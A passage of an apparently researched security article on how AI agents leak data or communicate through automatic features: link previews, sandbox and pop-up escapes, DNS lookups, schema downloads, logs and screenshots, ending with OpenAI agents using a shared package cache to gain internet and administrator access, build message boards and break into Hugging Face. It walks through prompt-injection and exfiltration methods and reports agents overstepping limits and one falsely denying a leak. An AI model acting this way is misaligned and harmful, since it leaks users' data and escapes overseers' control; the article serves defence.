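The test also counted preview requests, not thefts. A request shows that data in an agent's link can reach an outside server, but not how easily a hostile web page could make the agent write that link. That depends on the model and the agent's other defences. An agent that always resisted planted instructions could still appear in the log because its owner had asked it to post the test link.

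The finding about OpenClaw and Telegram is better supported than the rankings. PromptArmor named the configuration and the setting that controls previews, and reported that data stopped reaching its site when that setting was off. Anyone who runs OpenClaw can repeat this comparison with their own server.

### What has OpenClaw changed?

OpenClaw has since added its own versions of Slack's two preview settings, according to release notes from May 2026. These let an administrator turn off previews for the agent's replies without changing the whole workspace. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Slack*, lists link previews as off by default.

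OpenClaw's documentation lists no default for media previews, however. If OpenClaw leaves that setting unspecified, Slack previews media by default. According to Slack's description of its servers, they would then have to fetch every link to see whether it leads to media. OpenClaw's safer default may therefore remove the visible previews of web pages without stopping the requests. Rather than rely on this reading of the two companies' documentation, an administrator can set both options to false, have the agent post a harmless test link, and check the linked server's log for requests.

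Telegram previews are still on by default, according to OpenClaw's *Telegram*. The setting PromptArmor recommended still exists, but the documentation now describes its effect only for "rich text", an optional message format that is off by default. The setting may well still work for ordinary messages, as it did in February, but given the narrower description, it would be sensible to repeat the test after an update.

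### Previews that bring text in

Previews can also bring in an outsider's instructions, as they did in the experiment by Lan and colleagues. When Slack's bot fetches a page, it looks in the metadata for a title and description, which the page's owner has written for other software to read. An assistant that makes previews automatically, or reads a channel's messages together with their previews, takes this text into its context. A person who opens the page to check it may see nothing wrong, because browsers don't normally display the description.

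In that experiment the agent still needed a tool call to send the secrets out. In a messaging app, the preview of a link that an outsider posts in a shared channel could bring the instructions in, and the preview of a link in the agent's reply could send the data out. The log of tool calls might show only that the agent had read a channel and answered a message.

Slack's two settings would stop only the second half of such an attack, because they apply to messages that the agent's software posts, not to links from other people. To deal with incoming previews, the developer has to keep preview text out of the model's context or, if the agent needs that text, limit what it may do after reading it.

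### Who should turn previews off?

Three parties share responsibility for previews. The messaging service sets the default and decides what others can change, the agent's developer chooses the settings for each message, and the administrator connects the agent to the app and configures both. Each can reasonably believe that another has dealt with the problem. Slack let developers turn previews off, but Anthropic's connector left Slack's default in place. An administrator who had limited the connector to a private channel had good reason to think that its messages would stay there.

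Slack's advice to administrators does little to correct this. The company's guide *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* (Kemple, updated April 2026) recommends that administrators approve each new app and sort the permissions it requests by risk. But Slack's sample policy puts permission to post messages in the low-risk group that companies can always allow, and the guide doesn't mention link previews. Posting is low-risk if the only concern is who can read the message, but an agent that also reads private data and untrusted text can leak that data through the preview of a link it posts.

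PromptArmor argues that messaging services should offer preview settings and that agent developers should use them or let users choose. It would also like services to let people turn previews off for a particular chat or channel, so that agents can post there safely. Rehberger goes further and wants previews off by default in any AI software that posts to messaging apps. An allowlist could then restore them for domains the administrator trusts.

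Rehberger's default seems the better starting point. The developer knows that a language model wrote the message, whereas Slack may receive it as ordinary text from an app. Users also lose little when previews are off, since they can still click the link. An allowlist would have to be chosen carefully, because the trusted domains in the Copilot attacks included services that would load an attacker's URL on request.

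A rule for developers can't protect people who use software that nobody maintains, such as Anthropic's connector. Only Slack could have made every copy of the connector safe at once, by changing its own default. That would have removed previews from many harmless apps, such as those that post news stories or design files, unless their developers turned previews back on. Slack could reduce the disruption by changing the default only for apps whose developers declare them to be AI agents, but anyone who has abandoned a connector is unlikely to do that. Administrators have to find old software of this kind and either replace it or add the missing settings.

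## What else in the interface or runtime sends requests by itself?

Blocking outside images and turning off link previews does not stop every automatic request. Some assistants display whole web pages that the model has written, and a page can load much more than images. The computer that runs the agent's code looks up server names, and a code editor may download one file because another file mentions it.

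### Previews of generated web pages

People often ask an assistant for something such as a chart, a form or a small game. The model writes it as a web page, usually with some JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run. The product then shows a preview, so the user doesn't have to save the code and open it in a browser.

Running such a page is riskier than displaying text because its code runs inside an application where the user is logged in. Without protection, the code could read stored login data or contact any server. Products therefore put the page in a sandbox, here a frame that the browser keeps apart from the rest of the application. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT's sandbox stops a previewed page from reading the application's stored data and lets it contact outside servers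 only if the user agrees.

### What Lockdown Mode promised

The sandbox matters most to people who use Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for those who handle sensitive data. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says it "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use to extract data. This means the restriction holds whatever the model decides, so an attacker can't remove it by persuading the model. For example, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request out of OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode and limits the display of images.

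This follows Willison's advice to remove external communication from the lethal trifecta, and Willison (2026) wrote that the setting "looks really good to me".

OpenAI warns on its *Lockdown Mode* help page that planted instructions can still reach the model, and that data might still leave through connected apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" or new techniques. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and it doesn't automatically turn off every connected app in company-managed workspaces.

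For those workspaces, OpenAI advises administrators not to let ChatGPT write to an app unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the side effects. This rule is good but harder to follow than it looks. Rehberger's attack on Anthropic's connector used a private Slack channel, and posting to one would seem to satisfy the rule.

### How Check Point got around it

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way past Lockdown Mode through the page preview. ChatGPT intercepted a page's direct attempts to open a pop-up window, but the sandbox's permissions allowed pop-ups and did not restrict what they could do. The researchers opened a pop-up that ChatGPT did not intercept, and data from the conversation could leave through it. In the desktop application, the victim did not have to click anything.

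An attacker could deliver the page through a customised version of ChatGPT, a shared conversation or a prompt that the victim copied. The pop-up could also display a fake update notice to trick the victim into installing malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point disclosed it in November.

OpenAI had considered the risk from generated code. Lockdown Mode prevents users from approving network access for code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, but the pop-up didn't need approval. The weakness was that the interception had to anticipate every way a page might open a window. If the sandbox's permissions had forbidden pop-ups, the browser would have blocked any attempt that the interception missed.

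A week before Check Point's disclosure, the company Parameter Labs described another flaw in the same preview. An attacker could take over the account of someone who opened a shared ChatGPT conversation and clicked its preview once, because the page's code ran with the victim's login. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different. Still, two serious flaws in one component are a reason to re-examine its whole design as well as fix each flaw.

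Both attacks are closer to exploits than to ordinary use of an ambient feature, because they depended on escaping a sandbox. Rehberger found a leak in Microsoft's Copilot that needed no sandbox escape, only a browser's normal handling of a page.

### Fonts in Copilot's preview

Rehberger noticed in autumn 2025 that Copilot could display generated pages inside a chat. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Embrace The Red's write-up of his talk in Singapore, explains that Copilot removed image elements from these pages but kept the style rules that control their appearance. A style rule can name a font file on another server. The browser requests the file to draw the text, and the file's address can carry data just as an image's address can.

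The content security policy might have blocked the request, but it was more permissive for fonts than for images. It also varied among the Microsoft sites that host Copilot, so testing one product could not show that another was safe.

In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document that contained planted instructions and typed only "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot searched for an e-mail about a code, wrote a page that included the e-mail's contents in a font's URL, and displayed the page. Copilot normally showed a page's code first and left the user to switch to the preview, but the planted instructions could make Copilot open the preview itself.

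Rehberger then combined the leak with Copilot's long-term memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Once a hostile document had planted an instruction there, Copilot could leak any password the user later pasted into an unrelated conversation. The user saw only a small notice that Copilot had updated its memory. Microsoft's documentation stated in April 2026 that these updates create no entries in its audit log, so an investigator might struggle to find out when the leak began.

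Rehberger reported the preview leak on 16 October 2025. Microsoft reported that the combined attack through memory was fixed in December, but it didn't finish fixing the preview leak (CVE-2026-24299) until 5 March 2026.

Copilot's filter targeted images, but the danger came from any external file the page could load. A stricter preview would load no external files. Some generated pages would then look plainer or lose a feature, but a model can usually put the styles and simple drawings a page needs into the page itself.

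### What a name lookup gives away

A sandbox with no internet connection may still be able to look up server names. People and programs usually refer to servers by name, but networks deliver data to numerical addresses, so the domain name system (DNS) translates the names into addresses. For example, before contacting an invented server called `blue-teapot.pictures.example`, a program would use DNS to look up the server's address.

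1. The program asks a resolver, a server that looks up names for many computers. The resolver often belongs to an employer, a cloud company or an internet provider.
2. If the resolver has no stored answer, it finds the server responsible for names that end in `pictures.example`. The owner of that domain decides which server this is.
3. The resolver sends the full name to the responsible server and asks for the numerical address.
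4. The resolver passes the answer back, and only then does the program try to connect.

A firewall that blocks the connection acts at the last step, when the owner of `pictures.example` can already read "blue-teapot". The resolver contacted the owner's server on the program's behalf, as it would for any other name. One name has room for only about 250 characters, but a program can look up many names, and the answers can carry information back.

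ChatGPT had this gap in the environment where it runs Python code to analyse users' files. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet but left name lookups available. A single malicious prompt, which a user might copy from a productivity-tips website, could make ChatGPT send out a summary of each later message.

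The researchers also built a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. The test user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the data anywhere, so a user can't rule out such a leak by asking the assistant. According to Check Point Research, the model did not resist sending the data because it assumed that the environment could not send data out.

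The demonstration also supports Schroeder de Witt's point about narrow channels. Sending a long medical file through name lookups would take many requests, but the model had already reduced the file to its most sensitive conclusion.

The answers could also carry information, so the researchers were able to send commands into the environment and read the results, outside the safety checks that apply to a conversation. OpenAI told them it had already identified the underlying problem, and finished deploying its fix on 20 February 2026. Lockdown Mode still lets ChatGPT work on files that users upload, so it depends on this kind of gap staying closed.

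### Claude Code's list of safe commands

Claude Code asks the user before running most commands, but runs some without asking because Anthropic considers them safe. In 2025 these included several commands for testing connections and looking up domain names. They are harmless when a programmer types the name of a familiar server.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an attack in which the agent chose the name to look up. Instructions planted in a source file made Claude Code read a secret key from the developer's project and look up a server name containing it, without asking for approval. Rehberger controlled the server, so the lookup delivered the key to him. Claude had refused some of his more direct attempts, so the model's caution offered some resistance, but not enough to rely on.

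Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the name-lookup commands from the list. Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June, from version 1.0.4 onward. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic has since forced the vulnerable versions to update.

This leak began with an explicit action, unlike a preview request, so a log of the agent's commands would include that action. But the entry would look like a routine connection test to anyone who didn't know that a server's name can carry data.

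### SalesBleed

Name lookups also carried data out of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies put a Salesforce contact form on their website, and whatever a visitor enters becomes a record that an agent may later read. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the security company Zenity planted instructions in such a form, in an attack it named SalesBleed. When an agent processed the record, it retrieved company names and deal sizes, which then left through name lookups. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything.

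Salesforce already had a control against this type of leak. It removes external URLs from an agent's output unless an administrator has added them to a trusted list. Salesforce began enforcing the list for its agents in September 2025, after an earlier flaw called ForcedLeak. Ravia, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak.

The SalesBleed lookups bypassed this control. Poireault doesn't identify the component that made them. It may have been the browser that displayed the agent's answer, since browsers often look up the domain names in links before anyone clicks, to make the page open faster. If so, an address that the control failed to recognise could leak data even if nobody opened it.

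Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, and by 18 August Salesforce had fixed its address filter to remove the addresses it had missed. This stopped the reported attack, but another address that got past the filter might cause the same leak unless Salesforce has also limited which names its software can look up. PromptArmor adds that removing URLs deals with only part of the risk, and that the tools an agent can call need other defences, such as human approval.

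### Files that make a code editor act

When a programmer opens or saves a file, a code editor may automatically check it for errors, tidy its layout or download information about how the file should look. Many settings files are in JSON, a simple text format. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes the entries the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema so that it can mark mistakes and suggest entries while the programmer types.

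Automatic schema requests were a convenience with little risk when the programmer, or somebody the programmer trusted, chose the address. But an agent that edits files can choose it too. If a hijacked agent puts private data in the address, the editor sends the data out when it requests the schema. The agent only has to write a file in the project, which many editors let it do without approval.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025) records this flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, with a medium severity score of 5.9. Security researcher Ari Marzouk then found it in many other products. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 vulnerabilities that Marzouk had discovered over six months and named IDEsaster, 24 of which had CVE numbers. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and JetBrains' Junie. Marzouk reported attacks that worked against every AI editor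 tested.

Six products had the schema leak, and their vendors responded differently. The flaw has CVE numbers for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie, but not for GitHub Copilot or Amazon's Kiro. Anthropic added a security warning to Claude Code. A warning keeps the feature working for people who need it, but they still have to judge whether a project is safe, and the planted instructions may be in a file that nobody has read.

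Other IDEsaster attacks gave the attacker control of the victim's computer, which is much worse than a hidden channel. Some editors have settings that name a program to run, for example to check code. An agent that could change those settings without approval could make the editor run the attacker's program. The cause was similar, because the editor again acted automatically on a file that the agent had written.

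### What the fix costs programmers

Cursor stopped the leak in version 0.51.0 by turning off schema downloads by default, which also removed much of the help programmers get with common settings files. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, one user called coding without this help "truly horrible" but agreed that the change was the responsible choice.

A member of the Cursor team suggested turning downloads back on only in trusted projects. The user objected that an agent in a trusted project could still read files elsewhere on the computer and send them out, and the team member agreed. Both thought a list of trusted schema sites would be better. VS Code, the Microsoft editor that Cursor is based on, already has such a list, but Cursor had not adopted it and could not give a date for doing so.

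Such a list would restore most of what users lost, since many common schemas come from a few well-known sites. But Cursor would have to consider what outsiders can learn from activity on each site. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a leak through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which Claude Code's web tool could visit without asking permission. The site counts downloads, so a hijacked agent could signal to an attacker by downloading files the attacker had put there, using only requests to an approved site.

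### Old features and a new author

Marzouk blames the editor flaws on vendors that left the underlying editor out of their threat models. Marzouk told The Hacker News that they treated its features as "inherently safe because they’ve been there for years". This explanation is convincing for the schema leak, because programmers had used schema downloads for years and the feature became a way to steal data only when agents began to write the files.

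It explains the other cases less completely. Attackers were using name lookups to smuggle data out of networks long before AI agents existed, so sandbox designers had reason to expect the problem. But attackers usually had to get malicious software running inside the network first. An agent already runs there with permission to execute commands, so the attacker only has to get it to read some text. The page previews in ChatGPT and Copilot are recent, but fonts and pop-ups are much older web features.

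These older features were safe enough, though not in all circumstances, because the person who wrote the content rarely had both the private data and a reason to leak it. A stranger's web page could load a font from anywhere, but the stranger had not read the visitor's e-mail. A programmer could read the secret key in a project but had no reason to put it in a schema's address. A hijacked agent can read the e-mail or the key, and it writes what an attacker wants.

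## Can logs and notifications carry data to outsiders?

Unlike images, link previews and name lookups, logs and notifications can leak data without sending it to a server that an outsider controls. A record becomes a channel when people who aren't entitled to the data in it can read it, which can happen long after the agent has finished its work.

### The path of one log line

Suppose an online furniture shop's refund agent fails to complete a refund and writes an invented status message: "Refund failed for Ana Petrov, returned bed after surgery." Other software then passes the message on.

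1. The shop's server adds the message to a log file, which the engineers responsible for the agent can read.
2. A log collector, a program that gathers records from many machines, copies the line to a central store.
3. A dashboard shows recent errors to the whole engineering department.
4. The shop pays an outside company to analyse its errors, so the collector sends that company a copy as well.
5. The analytics company's support staff open the line when the shop reports a problem with the dashboard.

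Ana Petrov mentioned her surgery to get a refund, and now employees of a company she has never heard of can read about it. The agent's step was ordinary, the collector reacted automatically, and the data crossed a boundary, so the log meets the three conditions for a hidden channel. No attacker took part, but a hijacked agent could use the same route to send data to an attacker who can read any of the copies.

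Some agent programs send their makers far more than status messages. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, reports that a security researcher found xAI's coding agent Grok Build uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. The upload included a test key and a database password in readable form.

### The path of a notification

In many work tools, mentioning someone with an @ sign in a comment sends that person an e-mail or phone alert that quotes the comment. An agent that comments on a private design file and mentions an outside contractor may send the contractor part of the file's contents. The agent calls only the comment function, but the text of the comment helps determine who receives the alert. A calendar entry can work the same way, because the calendar service e-mails the description to every guest the agent adds. Deleting the comment or entry doesn't recall the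 e-mail.

There is little evidence that anyone has stolen data this way. The closest documented case, the Copilot Cowork flaw, differs in that the data left through images in e-mails to the agent's own user, so the attacker did not need to influence who received the e-mails. An administrator can test a particular tool for this problem by having the agent mention a test account outside the organisation and checking what that account receives.

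There is better evidence that such messages can carry instructions to an agent. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* summarises research from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 on browsers with a built-in agent. The agents treated text in calendar invitations, e-mails and social media posts as instructions. Attacks on ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome could redirect the agent to other services where the user was logged in, and requests for the user's approval did not reliably prevent this. The research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Invitations are convenient for attackers because some calendars display them before the recipient accepts.

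### PixelLeak

The largest documented exposure of agents' records involves screenshots. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories. They came from developers at more than 300 organisations, or 343 according to *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026). The images showed a utility company's billing records, a financial firm's console for moving money, and unannounced products.

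The developers had asked agents for ordinary work, which was to change how a program looked and show reviewers screenshots from before and after. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that people could drag a picture into a GitHub review page in a browser, but GitHub's command-line program had no way to attach one. The agents worked on the command line, so they created public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private review.

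Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and recorded the agent's reasoning. The agent had worked out that GitHub's image proxy, the server that fetches pictures for display, doesn't log in when it requests them, so pictures from a private repository would appear broken to the reviewers. Glow thinks agents at the affected organisations typically reasoned this way, although the images alone aren't enough to establish why each agent published them.

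An automatic feature thus helped cause the leak, but creating the public repository was an explicit action, and requiring approval for new public repositories could have prevented it. Most companies' own checks did not cover the images, which in 93 per cent of cases were in a repository under an employee's personal username, outside the company's GitHub account. Tools that scan for leaked secrets also generally read text, not pictures.

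At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, within a week of the first cases in early July. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

Sensitive text in a screenshot can also spread without the picture when an agent copies it into its next tool call, for example to take a note. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 test images to study this behavior. A text scanner at least has a chance of catching the copied text.

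### Secrets in saved approvals and build logs

When a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file. If the command contained a password, the file may contain it too, and a developer can publish the file along with the project. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings files and transcripts of conversations with the agent.

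*The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) gives Apiiro's total as 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's two figures add up to 2,282, so the reports probably count slightly different things. Deleting the file is not enough, and the owner must also cancel the password and issue a new one. GitHub warns in its documentation that secrets remain in a project's history after someone removes them from the current code, and that they spread to copies, backups and build logs.

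Build logs can carry data to the public more directly. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can run tests or start a coding agent whenever somebody reports a problem or proposes a change, and it writes the output to a log. According to an advisory reproduced by the security company Mondoo, anyone can read these logs if the repository is public.

In a laboratory test, Microsoft (2026) hijacked the GitHub version of Claude Code by planting instructions in text that the agent would read. Anthropic had sandboxed the agent's command-line tool but not its file-reading tool, so the agent was able to retrieve an API key that should have been out of its reach. The key could then leave through a web request, a public comment or, if full output was on, the build log. Full output is off by default, but the project's owner can turn it on, and GitHub's debug mode does so automatically. GitHub's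 scanner hides credentials it recognises, but it missed this key because the model had altered it. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the flaw.

This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how many secrets coding agents have left in public logs. Ordinary build software has left some. Rahal, writing for the company Truffle Security, shows a valid GitHub token in a public log from the build service Travis CI. Another service, CircleCI, had published a token printed backwards.

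### Accident, theft or signal?

People call all of these cases leaks, but the evidence differs according to whether anybody meant the data to get out.

Accidental exposure is well documented. In PixelLeak and the saved approvals, no outsider planted instructions, and the agents were doing what their users had asked. The published figures give the number of exposed images and passwords, but not how often strangers copied them.

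Most of the evidence that outsiders can steal data this way comes from experiments such as Microsoft's. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) also cites an attack called Log-To-Leak, which forced agents to send data out through their logging tools. Microsoft began its research after seeing real attempts to plant instructions in public repositories. Those attempts show that attackers are interested, but not that any have stolen data through a log.

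An agent might also deliberately put information in a record for another agent or a person outside to find. The nearest evidence is a Reuters article, *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. Those agents used websites rather than logs or notifications, so the possibility that one agent could signal to another through a log still needs testing.

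These differences affect which controls will work. A scanner can usually recognise a password leaked by accident, because it is still in its normal form. A hijacked agent can change that form, as in Microsoft's test. A password scanner would find nothing if an agent wanted to signal, because the agent could agree with the recipient on the meaning of harmless words and would not need to send a secret.

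### When a model reads the log

Logs can also carry text in from outsiders. A web server records failed requests, often including text the visitor typed, so almost anyone can write a few words into a company's log. This mattered less when only people read logs, but many companies now give them to a language model that looks for attacks, or to an agent that diagnoses and repairs faults. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues for treating such logs with the same suspicion as a web page or a stranger's document.

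Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested agents that manage computer systems and rely on telemetry (logs, performance measurements and records of how requests move through a system). Without any special access, the researchers sent faulty requests to three test applications. The resulting error records contained a false explanation of the fault and a harmful "repair", such as going back to a software version with a known weakness.

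The researchers tested every combination of the three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90 per cent of the 180 trials. In a separate comparison, ordinary prompt injections, which openly tell a model to abandon its task, never worked. The false repair was more persuasive because it looked like help with the agent's existing task.

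Shah's LogJack tested whether eight models would run commands planted in cloud logs. When allowed to make repairs, the models ran the planted command in anywhere from none of the trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B). When told to report findings without fixing anything, most models almost never ran it, but Llama still did in 30 per cent of trials. Filters from Microsoft and Google caught at most one of the 32 attacks, although they flagged the same text when Shah removed the log format.

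Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best result, never ran a planted command but ran other risky commands in 19.4 per cent of the trials. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, so an agent like this can cause damage without an attacker.

An attacker may also want a model to overlook an intrusion. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave GPT-4o mini attack records containing misleading text. The text succeeded in 26.6 per cent of cases on average, or 11.8 per cent with their best defence. Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without a defence, one type of misleading text made 96 per cent of them omit or play down the attack. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report a much higher average success rate of 83.4 per cent across three production models, which fell to 8.4 per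 cent with several layers of defence.

We can't rank the products by these percentages, because the studies used different tasks and definitions of success. Pandey and Bhujang's average, for instance, includes crude attacks that mostly failed. The models tested are also well behind the best ones of December 2026. Pasquini and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1 and 96 per cent on the older GPT-4o, so newer models may do better still. But whatever the model, strangers can write text that a trusted system then presents as evidence.

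### Keeping records without exposing them

A company that kept no logs would avoid all these problems, but it could not investigate its agents. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), which collects logs from coding agents on GitHub, explains that the instructions for an automated job describe only what should happen. The logs record the agent's tool calls, the restrictions it ran into and its attempts to recover. An investigator would need these details to tell a hijacked agent from an overeager one.

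Redacting secrets before the software writes the log protects every later copy, including the one at the outside analytics company. But Rahal explains that build services usually look for exact matches, so part of a password or a reformatted one can get through. Redaction can also destroy evidence of theft, such as a web address into which an agent has written stolen data.

GitHub (2026) announced in November that it would search the logs of finished jobs for known types of credential and alert the project's owner. Scanning afterward preserves the evidence and is a useful backup for redaction, but it is a poor replacement because in a public repository anyone may have read the secret before the alert arrives.

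Screenshots are harder to redact than text. Beaumont (2026), in *ScreenLeak*, observes that nearly every picture of a working computer contains names, e-mail addresses, customer details or keys. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that agents' records hold identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes computed from the data), with pointers to the full content. It gives cost as the reason, but fewer people would also see the content. A plain hash does not protect a short secret, though, because anyone can hash every possible six-digit login code and find the one that matches.

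Restricting who can read the full log keeps the evidence intact, so it is usually the better choice for material that investigators may need. The restriction has to apply to every copy. Locking the central log store does little if a company still sends each line to an outside vendor, and most of PixelLeak's images were in accounts that the company did not manage.

Short retention limits how much a later intruder can find, but it doesn't remove copies that somebody has already made. It also leaves investigators with less evidence. GH-AWTrace exists partly to preserve logs that GitHub's retention rules might otherwise delete. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, notes that GitHub stores the files that a build produces for up to 90 days. That may be too short if a leak goes unnoticed for several months.

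Making secrets expire sooner is often better than deleting logs sooner. In the flaw that Mondoo lists, an error message could print part of a GitHub access token, which GitHub's redaction missed because the token was incomplete. GitHub cancels that token when the job ends, so an attacker had only a short time to use it. The log could then stay available for an investigation at much less risk.

Treating log text as untrusted helps protect the model that reads it, but does not protect the privacy of the people the log mentions. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that replaces the parts an outsider could have written with neutral labels such as "User#12". None of their attacks succeeded with the filter in place. An agent rarely needs a visitor's exact words to diagnose a fault, and people can still read the original log. The filter works only if it covers every field that outsiders can fill,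 which required 132 templates for the test shop alone.

Such a filter can't correct false measurements. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rate. An attacker who submits false failure reports for a safe library can steer the agent to a malicious one without planting any instructions. The paper suggests comparing the reports that programs sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one source accounts for most of the bad results. Both checks require more record-keeping, but they use only the origin and number of the reports, not their private contents.

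## Can agents reach one another through shared services?

An attacker can mislead an agent by submitting false failure reports, because the agent relies on a record that outsiders can write to. Agents can also influence one another through shared records without an attacker. In 2026 this happened on ordinary shopping sites and, with much worse results, inside OpenAI's research systems.

### Traces on shopping sites

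BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web. Its questions are so hard that an agent may run hundreds of searches on one. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that some of these searches left lasting traces, because certain shopping sites create a page for any search phrase they receive and put the phrase in the page's address.

Suppose a question asks for the author of a forgotten cookbook, and an agent guesses that the author kept a lighthouse.

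1. The agent's search for "lighthouse keeper cookbook" reaches a shopping site.
2. The site creates a page for the phrase, although it sells no such book, and keeps the page.
3. A search engine finds the page and lists it.
4. Weeks later, another agent takes the same test, searches for something similar and comes across the page.

The later agent can see from the page what an earlier one guessed, although the page doesn't contain the answer. One agent in Anthropic's tests worked out what it had found, and noted in its reasoning that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle.

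The agents could leave these traces without intending to. They ran the searches the test asked for, and the sites automatically made the pages, presumably to attract visitors from search engines. The traces still meet the three conditions for a hidden channel, since they carry information between test runs that the testers meant to keep independent. Biologists call this kind of influence stigmergy, in which animals respond to marks others have left in their surroundings, as ants do when they follow a scent trail.

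The traces may not have helped any agent. A trace records a guess without showing whether it was right, and Anthropic's account doesn't establish that later agents solved more questions because of them. Anthropic lowered the best single-agent score of its model Claude Opus 4.6 from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent, but this was to correct for unintended solutions in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model also decrypted the test's answer key in two of 1,266 tasks, but this did not depend on the traces.

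The problem could grow, though, because every test run adds pages. Agents with the same question tend to try the same phrases, so they are likely to find one another's traces. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses was not enough, presumably because a site can create a new address for each new phrase. Testers also can't delete pages from someone else's online shop.

### Why the sandboxes shared a package cache

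OpenAI's agents found one another through a package cache that the company ran itself. A package is ready-made software that programmers build into their own programs, and they usually download it from a public registry. A package cache is a server inside an organisation that downloads packages from the registry for everyone and keeps a copy of each for later requests.

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. Agents that write software often need packages, so the company ran its own copy of Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, as a package cache. According to OpenAI's technical report, the cache let agents install packages without contacting the public registries directly, which reduced outside access and made the work more reliable.

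This was a reasonable design, because one internet connection is easier to guard than thousands. But the cache could reach the internet even though the sandboxes could not, and many sandboxes shared the cache and the same login details.

Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Before any agents tried to communicate, the cache was already collecting traces of their activity, much as the shopping sites did, and an agent could see which packages others had requested.

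### From one note to a message board

The main events ran from May to July 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in the cache |
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access through the cache |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over the cache |
| 4 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the cache unavailable |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt cache online, and tests resume the next day |
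| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter public summary, lists the rebuild under 8 July. The technical report's detailed log puts it on 6 July, as do Wijk and colleagues.

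The first note came from an agent in training that needed a protein database file for its task but could not access it. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it wrote to the cache: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its reasoning shows that it did not expect this to work. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes, and they added their own.

On 26 May, agents found a way to make the cache request outside addresses for them, rather than just fetch packages. They used the same general kind of flaw that let data leave through Bing in SearchLeak. They later shared the method on the message board.

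After the rebuild, agents started a message board that used the names of directories, or folders. A directory's name can hold a short sentence, and any agent that listed the directories could read it. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent found it could create directories, tested this for some hours, and then used a directory name to ask for help with a task it thought impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

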